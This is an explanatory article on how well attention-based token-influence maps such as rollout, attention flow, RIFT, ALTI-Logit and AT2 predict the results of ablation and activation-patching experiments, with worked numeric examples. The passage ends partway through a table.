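# Testing Token-Influence Maps Against Activation Patching and Ablation

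## What an influence map shows and why it needs testing

A token-influence map is a set of scores for how strongly each piece of text in a language model's input affects another piece or the model's answer. People draw these maps as heat-maps over the prompt or as grids of shaded cells, and use them to debug a model, look for bias, and find which of several retrieved facts an answer depends on. Most maps come from numbers the model already computes in a single run, chiefly its attention weights, so making them takes almost no extra computation. But they may be wrong about cause, because making them doesn't involve changing anything in the model and measuring the effect. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) notes that these tools are routinely used to show what a model "looks at", but that researchers have rarely checked them against experiments in decoder-only models, the GPT-like design that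 dominates text generation.

### From tokens to an answer

In the prompt "river: M, stone: K. river:", the correct continuation is "M". This is a small version of the lookup tasks that Jin and colleagues use, with similar records scattered through a few hundred tokens of filler.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. This example treats every word, letter and punctuation mark as one token, so the prompt has ten positions, from "river" at position 1 to the last colon at position 10. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In a decoder-only model, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The model predicts the next token from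 the last position, so "M" at position 3 can affect the prediction only if information from it reaches position 10.

Each layer has an attention block and a feedforward block. The feedforward block works on every position separately, so only attention carries information from one position to another. Each block adds its output to the vector at each position instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at position 10 by a matrix to get one number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

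An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, using matrices fixed in training. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to $i$:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The results $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights, which are positive and add up to one for each $i$. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, which is the only part a picture of attention weights covers. The values and output matrix determine what information is added. Elhage and colleagues stress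 that these two operations are separable.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studies prompts similar to the river prompt, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Earlier work reviewed in the paper found that a model gathers information about a group of linked words in the vector of the group's last token, and that attention retrieves it from there. If our prompt works the same way, an early layer would copy "river" into the vector at position 3, the position of "M". In a later layer, the final colon, which has by then picked up "river" from position 9, would produce a query that matches the key at position 3, and a head would copy "M" to the colon's position. The paper finds that real models combine this kind of matching with other mechanisms, including one that relies on the order of the groups in the text.

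### The map and the two claims people take from it

In an invented example, one late-layer head at position 10 puts a weight of 0.62 on "M", 0.14 on "K", and a total of 0.24 on the other tokens. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents a tool that would show the prompt twice, in two columns, with lines running from the final colon on the left to the tokens on the right. The line to "M" would be the thickest. Other tools shade a ten-by-ten grid, in which nearly half the cells are empty because no position attends to later ones. In the terms used below, "M" is a source token and position 10 is the target position.

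Each picture covers one attention head, so BERT-Large, a 2018 language model with 24 layers of 16 heads, gives 384 pictures for every input, as Vig points out. Most influence maps therefore combine many heads and layers into a single score per source token, using formulas that differ a good deal.

A reader who sees the thick line to "M" usually concludes that information moved from "M" to the final colon, and that the answer would have changed if "M" had been some other letter. Anyone who wants to debug a model or check a citation needs the second conclusion to be true. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines influence in that sense, counting tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect what the model generates. In Vig's example from one head of GPT-2, "She" attends strongly to "nurse" while "He" attends more to "doctor", and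 Vig suggests that such a picture could locate a source of gender bias. If that head does not drive the model's choice, repairing it will not fix the bias.

Information can move from a token without the answer depending on which token is there. The thinner line to "K" may reflect a head fetching, for example, the fact that the records hold single capital letters. If "K" were replaced with "P", the head would fetch the same fact and the answer would still be "M". Similarly, if the prompt contained "river: M" twice, a head might draw on both copies, and changing either one alone might not change the answer because the other is enough.

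A reader can just as easily underestimate a token's influence. In the account above, the model needs the first "river" because nothing else marks "M" as the right letter. But the contribution from "river" reached position 3 in an early layer and continued through the later layers in the vector at "M", so the late head doesn't need to attend to position 1. A map of that head would show a faint line to "river", and a reader would conclude that the word hardly matters. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) makes this mixing its central objection to raw attention weights, because in the higher layers a link to a position is no longer a link to the token that started there. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) gives the same warning about statements such as "this word attends to that word".

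Attention weights alone are weak evidence even of where information moves. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attention weight leaves out the size of the vector it multiplies, so a large weight on a tiny vector moves very little. Vig also notes that GPT-2 heads often direct attention to the first token of a text, probably when they have nothing to retrieve. Our prompt begins with "river", so a map could give that word a high score for a reason unrelated to the lookup.

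The main problem is that a map describes one run of the model, while a claim about dependence is about a run that never took place. Changing the first "river" to "cloud" changes the keys, removes the match at position 3, and produces different weights. We can't work out the new weights from the original ones. Researchers have argued since 2019 over how much attention weights can explain. Jain and Wallace reported that altering attention often barely changed a model's predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this did not rule out an explanatory role. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) observes that this debate drew largely on encoder models that classify texts, not on models that generate them.

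### Ablation and activation patching

The direct way to test whether the answer depends on a token is to change the token, or the vectors that carry it, and run the model again.

Ablation means removing something and measuring the change in the output. The thing removed may be a token, a connection or a whole component such as a head. Removal may mean deletion, or overwriting with zeros, with an average, or with a value sampled from elsewhere. For a token, Ferrando and colleagues give the basic measure as

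$$f_w(x) - f_w(x_{-i})$$

where $f_w$ is the model's logit or probability for the answer $w$, $x$ is the prompt and $x_{-i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. If the difference is zero, they conclude that the token has no influence. That inference is too quick for the prompt with two copies of "river: M", and interventions have other defects too, but at least the measurement concerns the right thing.

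Activation patching replaces part of the model's internal state instead of removing it, as ablation does. An experimenter runs the model on a second prompt, such as "river: T, stone: K. river:", and saves its internal vectors. The experimenter then runs the original prompt but overwrites one vector, such as the residual stream at position 3 after layer 10, with the saved one. If the output shifts from "M" towards "T", the vector at that place was carrying the letter. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the letter is carried at each layer. Even when the output doesn't change to "T", the experimenter can measure how much the lead of "M" over "T" falls and compare this effect across tokens.

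The second prompt determines which fact the experiment is about. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in vectors from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching in vectors from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it stores the language. Zeroing a vector would disturb both the landmark and the language, along with everything else the vector holds.

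*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and editing mechanisms in language models, calls causal methods of this kind the gold standard for localisation. It defines the effect of an object as the change in output when that object is forced to take a given value and all other causal factors stay fixed. In ordinary patching, "fixed" does not apply to the later layers, which recompute their outputs from the altered vector, so the measured effect includes all the resulting changes.

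An intervention tests a claim about dependence by running the model under the change the claim is about. Inspecting the weights more closely cannot do this, whatever formula is used. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces the field's move from looking at attention to manipulating it, and treats visualisation as a way to suggest hypotheses and intervention as the way to check them. The main reason to use a map is that it takes less computation. Measuring every token of a prompt by replacement takes at least one run of the model per token, whereas Jin and colleagues can score a whole prompt from a single run with a few milliseconds of extra arithmetic. A map would be worth having if it reliably predicted the results of interventions, so it should be judged by that standard.

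### Looking right and being right

An influence map can convince its readers and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

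They therefore argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the map. The correct answer to the task should not be the standard either. Suppose the model gets our prompt wrong and answers "K". A map that highlights "M" would look sensible to anyone who knows how the puzzle works, but it would probably be false, because a faithful map has to show what led the model to "K".

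Having many maps to choose from makes this worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show where three attention heads in one model put their weight for a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head puts high weight on "27", "21" and "25", the distances of the kicks, while the other two focus on seemingly unrelated parts of the text. Most people would publish the first head's map. But with hundreds of heads, some will match a reader's expectations whatever the model is doing, so choosing by eye favors maps that look plausible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead remove random parts of the input, measure the effects, and use these to learn how much to trust each head.

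Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. They recommend assessing how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and kind of input.

### Three ways to test a map

Rank comparison is the most common way to measure how faithful a map is. Jin and colleagues take 12 source tokens in each prompt, replace each one twice with a random token of the same kind, and record how far the answer's lead over a fixed wrong letter shifts. They then compare the map's ranking of the 12 tokens with the ranking by measured effect, using a Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

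Testing a map against an intervention assumes that the intervention gives the right answer, which it may not. Some researchers therefore test maps on models whose mechanism is known, usually because somebody deliberately built or trained it in. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer, which responds to the two words together. A faithful map has to give weight to both words and to nothing else. The same case shows how an intervention can mislead. If an experimenter starts from a prompt of random words and restores only the head's output, the model does not predict "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. With no other evidence, the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the head plays no part.

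Averages over many prompts also hide what went wrong in any one of them, so single disagreements are worth studying. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports one in a transformer trained on a number theory problem, where the input position with the largest patching effect receives almost no attention. The position may have influenced the output by a route that the attention weights do not show, or the patch may have disturbed something else. Telling these explanations apart would require examining that position more closely.

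## How token-influence maps are computed

Most influence maps start from the attention weights of a single run and differ in how they combine them. A small invented example shows how much the formula matters. Take a model with three tokens, two layers and one head per layer, and ask how strongly each token influences position 3 after layer 2. The attention weights in layer 1 are

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&0.5&0\\0.4&0.4&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

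In row 3, position 3 puts 0.4 of its attention on token 1, 0.4 on token 2 and 0.2 on itself. In layer 2, the output at position 3 depends only on the last row, which is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3).

### Raw and averaged attention

The simplest map is a row of attention weights. In the example, the last row of layer 2 ranks token 2 first, token 3 second and token 1 last. Real models have many heads per layer, so people usually average over the heads, and often over the layers too. Averaging position 3's weights over both layers gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which ties tokens 1 and 3. Jin and colleagues also test the largest weight a token receives in any layer. Those maxima are (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) in the example, which ranks token 1 above token 3.

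Averaging over heads weights every head equally. If one head in 32 puts 0.96 of its weight on "M" and the other 31 put none there, the average is 0.03, even if the answer depends entirely on that one head. A map of the last layer alone also leaves out the mixing of tokens in earlier layers. Half of position 2's attention in layer 1 went to token 1, so by layer 2 the vector at position 2 no longer represents only token 2.

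### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout to account for this mixing. Suppose that attention copied vectors between positions without altering them. If $V$ holds the vectors entering a layer, the attention block adds $AV$ and the residual connection keeps $V$, so the result is $(A+I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rows of $A+I$ add up to two, and halving them gives shares:

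$$W^\ell=\tfrac12\left(A^\ell+I\right),\qquad R=W^L W^{L-1}\cdots W^1$$

Here $A^\ell$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and the score of source $s$ for target $t$ is the entry $R_{ts}$.

In the example, the rows of $W^1$ are (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and the last row of $W^2$ is (0.05, 0.3, 0.65). Multiplying the matrices multiplies the weights along each route from source to target and then adds up the routes. Token 1 has three routes to position 3. It can stay at its own position until layer 2 (1 × 0.05), pass through position 2 (0.25 × 0.3), or move to position 3 in layer 1 and stay there (0.2 × 0.65). These add up to 0.255, compared with 0.355 for token 2 and 0.39 for token 3, so rollout ranks token 3 first. Token 3's score is higher because the residual connection receives half the weight in every layer.

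That equal split is a guess about how much the attention block contributes. Silva, de Domenico and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Attention to What Matters*, report that the vector already at a position is typically about 100 times as long as the update that attention adds to it. Their corrected map, Influence, weights the two by length. With a ratio of exactly 100 to 1 and value vectors of equal length, tokens 1 and 2 in the example would fall to about 0.005 and 0.010, and token 3 would get the remaining 0.985. Weighting by length is also an assumption, because a long vector may have little effect on the answer.

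### Attention flow

Attention flow, from the same paper as rollout, uses the same graph and weights but treats each weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. A source's score is the largest total flow it can send to the target when no link carries more than its capacity and everything that enters an intermediate point also leaves it. A route can therefore carry no more than its narrowest link allows, and routes that share a link must share its capacity.

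For token 1, the three routes carry 0.05, 0.25 and 0.2, a total of 0.5. For token 2, 0.3 flows through position 2 and 0.2 through position 3, also a total of 0.5. Token 3 has one route, which carries 0.6. Attention flow gives tokens 1 and 2 the same score, but rollout gives them clearly different scores. The attention flow scores add up to 1.6, so they are not shares of a whole. Abnar and Zuidema describe them as the maximum possibility of a token's identity reaching the higher layers.

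Abnar and Zuidema tested both maps on encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. They warned that in a decoder both maps would be biased towards the first tokens, and advised correcting for the number of positions each token can reach. The bias arises because earlier tokens have more routes to the target. In this example, token 1 has three, token 2 has two and token 3 has one. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes *FlowTracer*, a variant that keeps the flow graph but reweights each link by how well it can reach the part of the text under study.

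### The best single route

RIFT, the map that Jin and colleagues propose, scores a token by its best route alone. They treat each entry of $W^\ell$ as the conductance $c$ of a wire, so that its resistance is $1/c$. Resistances along a route add up, and the score is the inverse of the smallest total:

$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s)=\left(\min_{P:\,s\to t}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{c_\ell(P)}\right)^{-1}$$

where $P$ is a route from the source to the target and $c_\ell(P)$ is the conductance of the link it uses in layer $\ell$. Weak links are costly under this formula, since a link of weight 0.01 adds 100 to the total.

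The number of routes explodes in a real model, but a dynamic program finds the best one without listing them. It works backwards from the target and records, for every position, the lowest resistance of the remaining journey. In the example, the journey from positions 1, 2 and 3 through layer 2 costs 1/0.05 = 20, 1/0.3 = 3.33 and 1/0.65 = 1.54. Token 1 then compares three totals:

- staying put in layer 1: 1 + 20 = 21
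- moving to position 2: 4 + 3.33 = 7.33
- moving to position 3: 5 + 1.54 = 6.54

The last total is the smallest, so token 1 scores 1/6.54, or about 0.153. The best path from token 2 stays at its own position until it moves in layer 2, for a total of 4.67 and a score of 0.214. Token 3 scores 0.312. For $L$ layers and $T$ tokens, the program takes time proportional to $LT^2$ and scores every source in one sweep.

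Staying on the residual connection for a layer adds between 1 and 2 to a route's length, while moving to another position adds at least 2, so good routes tend to make few moves. In 94–100% of the prompts in the main tests, the best route from the token holding the answer moved just once. In those cases, RIFT roughly looks up the strongest attention from the answer position to that token, adjusted for how easily the vectors persist before and after the move.

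Two related scores help show the effect of choosing a single route. The widest-path score depends only on a route's weakest link. Effective resistance uses the same wires as RIFT but lets current spread over all of them, so extra routes always help. In the example, the inverse of effective resistance ranks token 3 last because it has only one route.

| Map | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
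| Attention in layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Attention averaged over layers | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2, then 1 and 3 tied |
| Largest attention in any layer | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Rollout | 0.255 | 0.355 | 0.390 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Attention flow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3, then 1 and 2 tied |
| Inverse effective resistance | 0.337 | 0.367 | 0.312 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Widest path | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3, 2, 1 |
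| RIFT | 0.153 | 0.214 | 0.312 | 3, 2, 1 |

Without any intervention on the model, the eight maps from one forward pass rank the tokens in five different orders. They differ mostly on token 3, which is at the target position and gains influence through the residual connection. All of them rank tokens 1 and 2 in the same order except attention flow, which ties them. But all eight maps use the same attention weights, and including the vectors that those weights multiply can reverse even that order.

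### The vectors behind the weights

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head at position $i$ as a sum over source positions:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $f$ applies the head's value and output matrices. They score the link from $j$ to $i$ by the length of the vector it adds, $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$. If the transformed vectors in layer 2 of the example had lengths 2, 0.2 and 1, the scores would be 0.2, 0.12 and 0.3. Token 2 would then rank last despite having by far the largest weight.

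In one head of BERT, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage, larger weights tended to go with shorter lengths, with a Spearman correlation of −0.69. BERT's heads give this token a lot of attention, but it adds little to their output.

Lengths say nothing about direction, however, and two long vectors can cancel each other out. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, compare each added vector with the total instead. If the vector at some point in the model is a sum $y=z_1+\dots+z_m$, they define

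$$\mathrm{importance}(z_j,y)=\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k},\qquad p_j=\max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\ 0\right)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Take $z_1=(3,1)$, $z_2=(1,1)$ and $z_3=(-1,0)$, which add up to $(3,2)$. The values of $p$ are 4, 2 and 0, so the importances are two thirds, one third and zero. The vector that works against the total gets nothing, even though removing it would change the result. A component whose job is to suppress a wrong answer could drop out of the map for this reason.

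Ferrando and Voita trace backwards from the final vector at the target position, keeping at each step only the links whose importance exceeds a threshold. The links can be attention heads, residual connections or feedforward blocks. The result is a diagram of the route through the model rather than one score per token, and a lower threshold makes it denser. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents software that draws these diagrams and shows a head's attention weights beside its contributions. The weights in a row add up to one, while the contributions add up to the head's importance at that step, so a head that adds little looks pale no matter where it attends.

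### Maps for a particular answer

None of the formulas so far includes the model's answer. In the river prompt, they give the same scores whether we ask why the model favored "M" or why it didn't pick "K". They measure links between positions, or between an input token and a later vector, but not that vector's effect on the output.

Gradient times input starts from the output. For an answer $w$ and an alternative $f$, the contrastive version that Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use as a baseline is

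$$g_s=\nabla_{x_s}\left(m_w-m_f\right)\cdot x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the initial vector of token $s$ and $m_w$ and $m_f$ are the model's outputs for the two answers. The gradient gives the slope of the difference as each entry of $x_s$ changes. Its product with $x_s$ is a straight-line estimate of what would be lost if the whole vector shrank to zero. That is not the same change as replacing "M" with "T". The score has a sign, so a token can count for or against the answer. Some researchers take the size of the gradient alone, which loses the sign and measures only how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's vector.

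ALTI-Logit, the map that the 2023 paper proposes, computes a signed, answer-specific score without gradients. It first calculates how many logits each intermediate vector adds to the answer at each layer. It then divides that amount among the input tokens using a rollout, whose weights depend on how close each part is to the total, as in information flow routes. In the paper's example, one vector adds 10 logits to the prediction and is half made of "upon", while another adds 4 and is a quarter made of it. "Upon" therefore gets credit for 5 + 1 = 6 logits.

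The paper also compares maps for "A report about the Impressionists has", where GPT-2 Small has to prefer "has" to "have". ALTI-Logit highlights "report", the noun that determines the verb form. Gradient times input, the size of the gradient and the effect of deleting each word do not, and they disagree with one another. Ferrando and colleagues treat the match with grammar as evidence for their map. But grammar determines which word the model ought to rely on, and the deletion results are at least a reason to ask whether GPT-2 Small did rely on it.

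### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep every head separate and learn how much each one should count. Their method, AT2, scores source $s$ for a generated response $Y$ as

$$\tau_s=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,\overline{A}_{\ell h}(Y,s)$$

where $\overline{A}_{\ell h}(Y,s)$ is the attention that head $h$ of layer $\ell$ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient. If fitting gave the single heads of the three-token example coefficients of 1 and 0.2, the scores would be (0.42, 0.52, 0.26). With the coefficients reversed they would be (0.18, 0.68, 0.34), and tokens 1 and 3 would change places.

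The coefficients are fitted on 2,000 training examples, with 32 ablations run on each. Each ablation hides a random subset of the source tokens, half of them on average, from all the attention heads, and the new probability of the original response is recorded. The prediction for an ablation is the sum of the scores of the remaining tokens. The coefficients are chosen to maximize the correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities, which are first transformed to stretch the values near zero and one. The coefficients then stay fixed for new prompts.

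AT2 therefore arguably measures effects on the output, although its only input when scoring a new prompt is the attention weights. The answer affects the scores only through the response text. For a one-token answer, the relevant weights come from the last position of the prompt, before the model has produced anything, so the scores would be the same for "M" and "K". Both the coefficients and the scores can be negative.

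*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) combines a rollout, a measure of curvature (how the slope of the output changes), and the shift in the model's predictions when a token is masked. The rollout includes the value vectors and covers only routes that end at the target. AT2 learns from ablations, and HETA's masking is an ablation, so a test that removes tokens in the same way gives both an advantage over maps computed without interventions.

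### Costs and what the scores mean

Jin and colleagues timed several maps on question-answering prompts. Rollout took 0.1 milliseconds per prompt and RIFT took 1.3 milliseconds, both on a CPU. Attention flow took about 73 seconds because their program solved a separate flow problem for each source. Replacing each token and rerunning the model took 4.4 seconds for one model and 11.4 seconds for another on a GPU. The hardware differs and faster flow methods exist, but in this setup attention flow took longer than the reruns it was meant to avoid.

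AT2 is trained once, which takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new example then takes less than half the time of one pass. Ferrando and Voita report that information flow routes took 5 seconds on a task where an automated search by patching took 8 minutes.

| Map | Depends on the answer? | Has a sign? | What it scores | Cost beyond the original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
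| Raw or averaged attention | No | No | Link between positions | Almost none |
| Rollout | No | No | Link from input token to later vector | One matrix product per layer |
| Attention flow | No | No | Link from input token to later vector | One flow problem per source |
| RIFT | No | No | Link from input token to later vector | One sweep through the layers |
| Value-vector length | No | No | Link within one attention block | Computing the transformed vectors |
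| Information flow routes | No | No | Links along a route through the model | Comparing the vectors at each step |
| Gradient times input | Yes | Yes | Input's effect on the output | One backward pass |
| ALTI-Logit | Yes | Yes | Input's effect on the output | Splitting up the stored vectors |
| AT2 | Only through the response text | Possibly | Input's effect on the output | Half a pass or less, after training |

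These compute requirements assume that the attention weights are available. Many fast implementations never store the full attention matrices, so RIFT and rollout need a slower implementation that does, and AT2 recomputes the weights it needs.

### Holding attention fixed

Rollout, value-vector lengths, information flow routes and ALTI-Logit all treat the attention weights as constants, fixed at their values from the original run. Elhage and colleagues show that this makes a transformer with only attention blocks linear, if we ignore the rescaling of vectors between layers. The model's output is then a sum with one term for every route from an input token. Each term multiplies the attention weights along the route by the matrices that transform the vector on the way.

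Rollout keeps the attention weights but drops the value and output matrices. Jin and colleagues remark that influence would equal rollout if attention stayed fixed, but this would also require that the value and output matrices copy vectors unchanged and that the model have no feedforward blocks.

Even under those conditions, rollout fails when a new token redirects attention. Suppose each vector in the three-token example is a single number, with values 2, 5 and 1, and the heads copy these numbers unchanged. The final value at position 3 is then 10.7, four times the rollout-weighted average, because each layer adds instead of averaging. If a token of value 0 replaces token 1 and attention stays fixed, the final value drops by 2.04, to 8.66.

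But suppose position 3's query matches the new token less well, so that its attention in layer 1 changes from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Position 3 now draws more from token 2, and the final value drops by 0.09 to 10.61, less than a twentieth of the drop the linear calculation gave. The linear calculation can also underestimate the effect, as when changing "river" to "cloud" removes the match that a late head relies on.

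Attention flow and RIFT also use only the original weights. They take minimums where a linear model would add and multiply, so their scores do not correspond to the output of any linear model. Only experiments can show how those scores relate to the effect of a replacement.

Gradient times input accounts for changes in attention, but only in response to very small changes in the input. The slope of an attention weight $a$ with respect to its matching score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at $a=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $a=0.99$. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the gradient through that token's key is therefore close to zero, even though replacing the token could shift the head's attention elsewhere.

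During AT2's training, the model recomputes its attention weights after every ablation, so attention can change freely. But AT2 still predicts the effect as a sum over sources, and a sum cannot represent two tokens when either alone is enough to produce the output. For the prompt with two copies of "river: M", a sum fitted to random ablations would assign half the effect to each copy. It would correctly predict the effect of removing both, but wrongly predict that removing one has half that effect.

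## The interventions used as the reference, and where they mislead

Removing one copy of "river: M" and rerunning the model would expose AT2's error on that prompt. But there are several ways to remove a token, and they can give different results, so a token's reference effect is always the change in output under one stated intervention.

### What each intervention changes

Deletion removes the token from the text, so every later token moves one place left. Without "M", the river prompt becomes "river:, stone: K. river:", which has nine positions and a record with no letter. Masking keeps all ten positions but stops the attention heads from attending to position 3. AT2's training ablations use masking.

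Blank-out replaces the token's initial vector with zeros, but this removes less than it seems to. In a model without bias terms, the first layer computes a key of zeros for the blank position, so every query matches it with a score of 0. The softmax turns that score into a positive weight, so the position still takes a share of the attention even though its value vector adds nothing. Its own query is also zero, so it attends equally to every position up to itself and, after one layer, holds a blend of the tokens before it.

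Replacement puts a different token in the same position, such as "T" in place of "M". The prompt keeps its length and format, so this tests whether the answer depends on which letter is there, not on whether there is a letter.

Attention knockout cuts a link between two positions and leaves the input unchanged. To cut the link from "M" to the final colon, the experimenter sets the matching score between positions 10 and 3 to minus infinity, in one head or in all heads over a range of layers. The attention weight on "M" becomes zero, and the softmax scales up the weights on the other tokens so that they sum to one. The invented head from earlier put 0.62 on "M", 0.14 on "K" and 0.24 on everything else. After the cut, the weight on "K" rises to 0.14/0.38, about 0.37. If the model now answers "K", the extra attention to "K" may be part of the reason. "M" can still reach position 10 indirectly,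 for example through the comma after it.

Activation patching replaces the vector at one position and layer with the corresponding vector from a run on another prompt. Noising inserts a vector from a second prompt into a run on the original and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. Denoising inserts a vector from the original into a run on the second prompt and measures how much of the lead comes back. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, counts three runs per experiment, one for each prompt and one with the inserted vector.

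### Measuring the effect

Let $x$ be the river prompt and $x'$ the same prompt with "T" in place of "M". The logit difference $D$ is the logit of "M" minus the logit of "T". If $h$ and $h'$ are the vectors at the chosen position and layer in the two runs, the effects are

$$E_{\text{noise}}=D(x)-D(x\mid h\leftarrow h'),\qquad E_{\text{restore}}=D(x'\mid h'\leftarrow h)-D(x')$$

where the arrow means "overwrite with". An ablation uses the first formula, with zeros or an average in place of $h'$.

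Suppose $D$ is 5 on the original prompt and −5 on the second, and noising one vector lowers it to 1 on the original, an effect of 4. Dividing the effect by the gap of 10 between the two prompts, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests, gives 0.4. This makes effects easier to compare across prompts, but it also magnifies noise when the gap is small. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) takes the absolute value of the change, so a head that suppresses "M" gets the same score as one that promotes it equally strongly.

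Logits are usually a better scale than probabilities. If "M" and "T" were the only possible answers, a fall in the probability of "M" from 0.999 to 0.99 would look negligible, but the logit difference would drop by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses logits for patching because the softmax makes probabilities collapse once a token falls out of the top predictions. But the logit difference can also miss a token's influence. A token that makes the model answer with a capital letter raises the logits of "M" and "T" together, so it gets a score near zero.

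If the response is longer than one token, the experimenter must also choose between scoring the original response and letting the model write a new one.

### Which maps an intervention can test

Deleting an input token does not test a map's score for a link between two positions, because the deletion also changes everything that other positions had gathered from the token. The answer to the river prompt depends on the first "river", but the late head that fetches "M" attends to that word only weakly. Deleting "river" will probably change the answer a lot, which seems to contradict the low score that a map of that head gives the link from "river" to the final colon. The score may still be correct, because that link itself may carry very little.

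The total effect of "river" on the answer includes all these changes. Its direct effect on the final position is the part that remains when the vectors at the positions in between stay fixed. To measure it, an experimenter could replace "river" and overwrite the vectors at positions 2 to 9 with their saved values in every layer, so that only attention from position 10 to position 1 can carry the change. Attention knockout is a simpler test of a single link.

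Rollout, attention flow and RIFT score the connection between an input token and a later vector, so replacing the token is a reasonable way to test them. Strictly, the test should measure the change in that vector. Most users care about the answer, but testing against the answer assumes that whatever changes the vector also changes the choice between "M" and "T", which none of the three formulas assumes.

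For maps that score an effect on the answer, the formula often implies an intervention. Gradient times input estimates the loss from shrinking a vector to zero, which is blank-out. AT2 learns from masking. ALTI-Logit holds attention fixed, so a matching test would freeze the attention weights during the intervention. A map that passed this test would have correct arithmetic, but its readers want to know what happens when attention can change.

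| What the map scores | Examples | Suitable intervention | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between two positions | Raw attention, value-vector length | Attention knockout in the same head and layer | Vector at the target position, then the answer |
| Input token's link to a later vector | Rollout, attention flow, RIFT | Replacing the token | That vector; using the answer adds an assumption |
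| Input token's effect on the answer | Gradient times input, ALTI-Logit, AT2 | Replacement, and the intervention the formula implies | Logit difference |
| Component on a route | Information flow routes | Ablating or patching the component | Logit difference |

### Redundancy

Even a well-matched intervention can give the wrong answer, although the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that activation patching allows researchers to make "definitive causal claims". If the model has the same information in two places, patching one of them may leave the output unchanged. In that case, an unchanged output doesn't show that the relevant information was somewhere else, contrary to *PatchLens*.

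Whether a token looks important can depend on whether the experimenter masks or replaces it. If the prompt contains two copies of "river: M", masking either one alone may leave the answer unchanged, so both would get a reference effect of zero even if the model used both. Replacing one "M" with "T" makes the prompt contradict itself, which might sharply reduce the lead of "M".

The direction of a patch matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two small circuits, one that works if either of two parts is present and one that needs both. Let the output be 1 when the circuit works and 0 when it doesn't, and let the second prompt lack both parts:

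| Circuit | Effect of noising one part | Effect of restoring one part |
|---|---|---|
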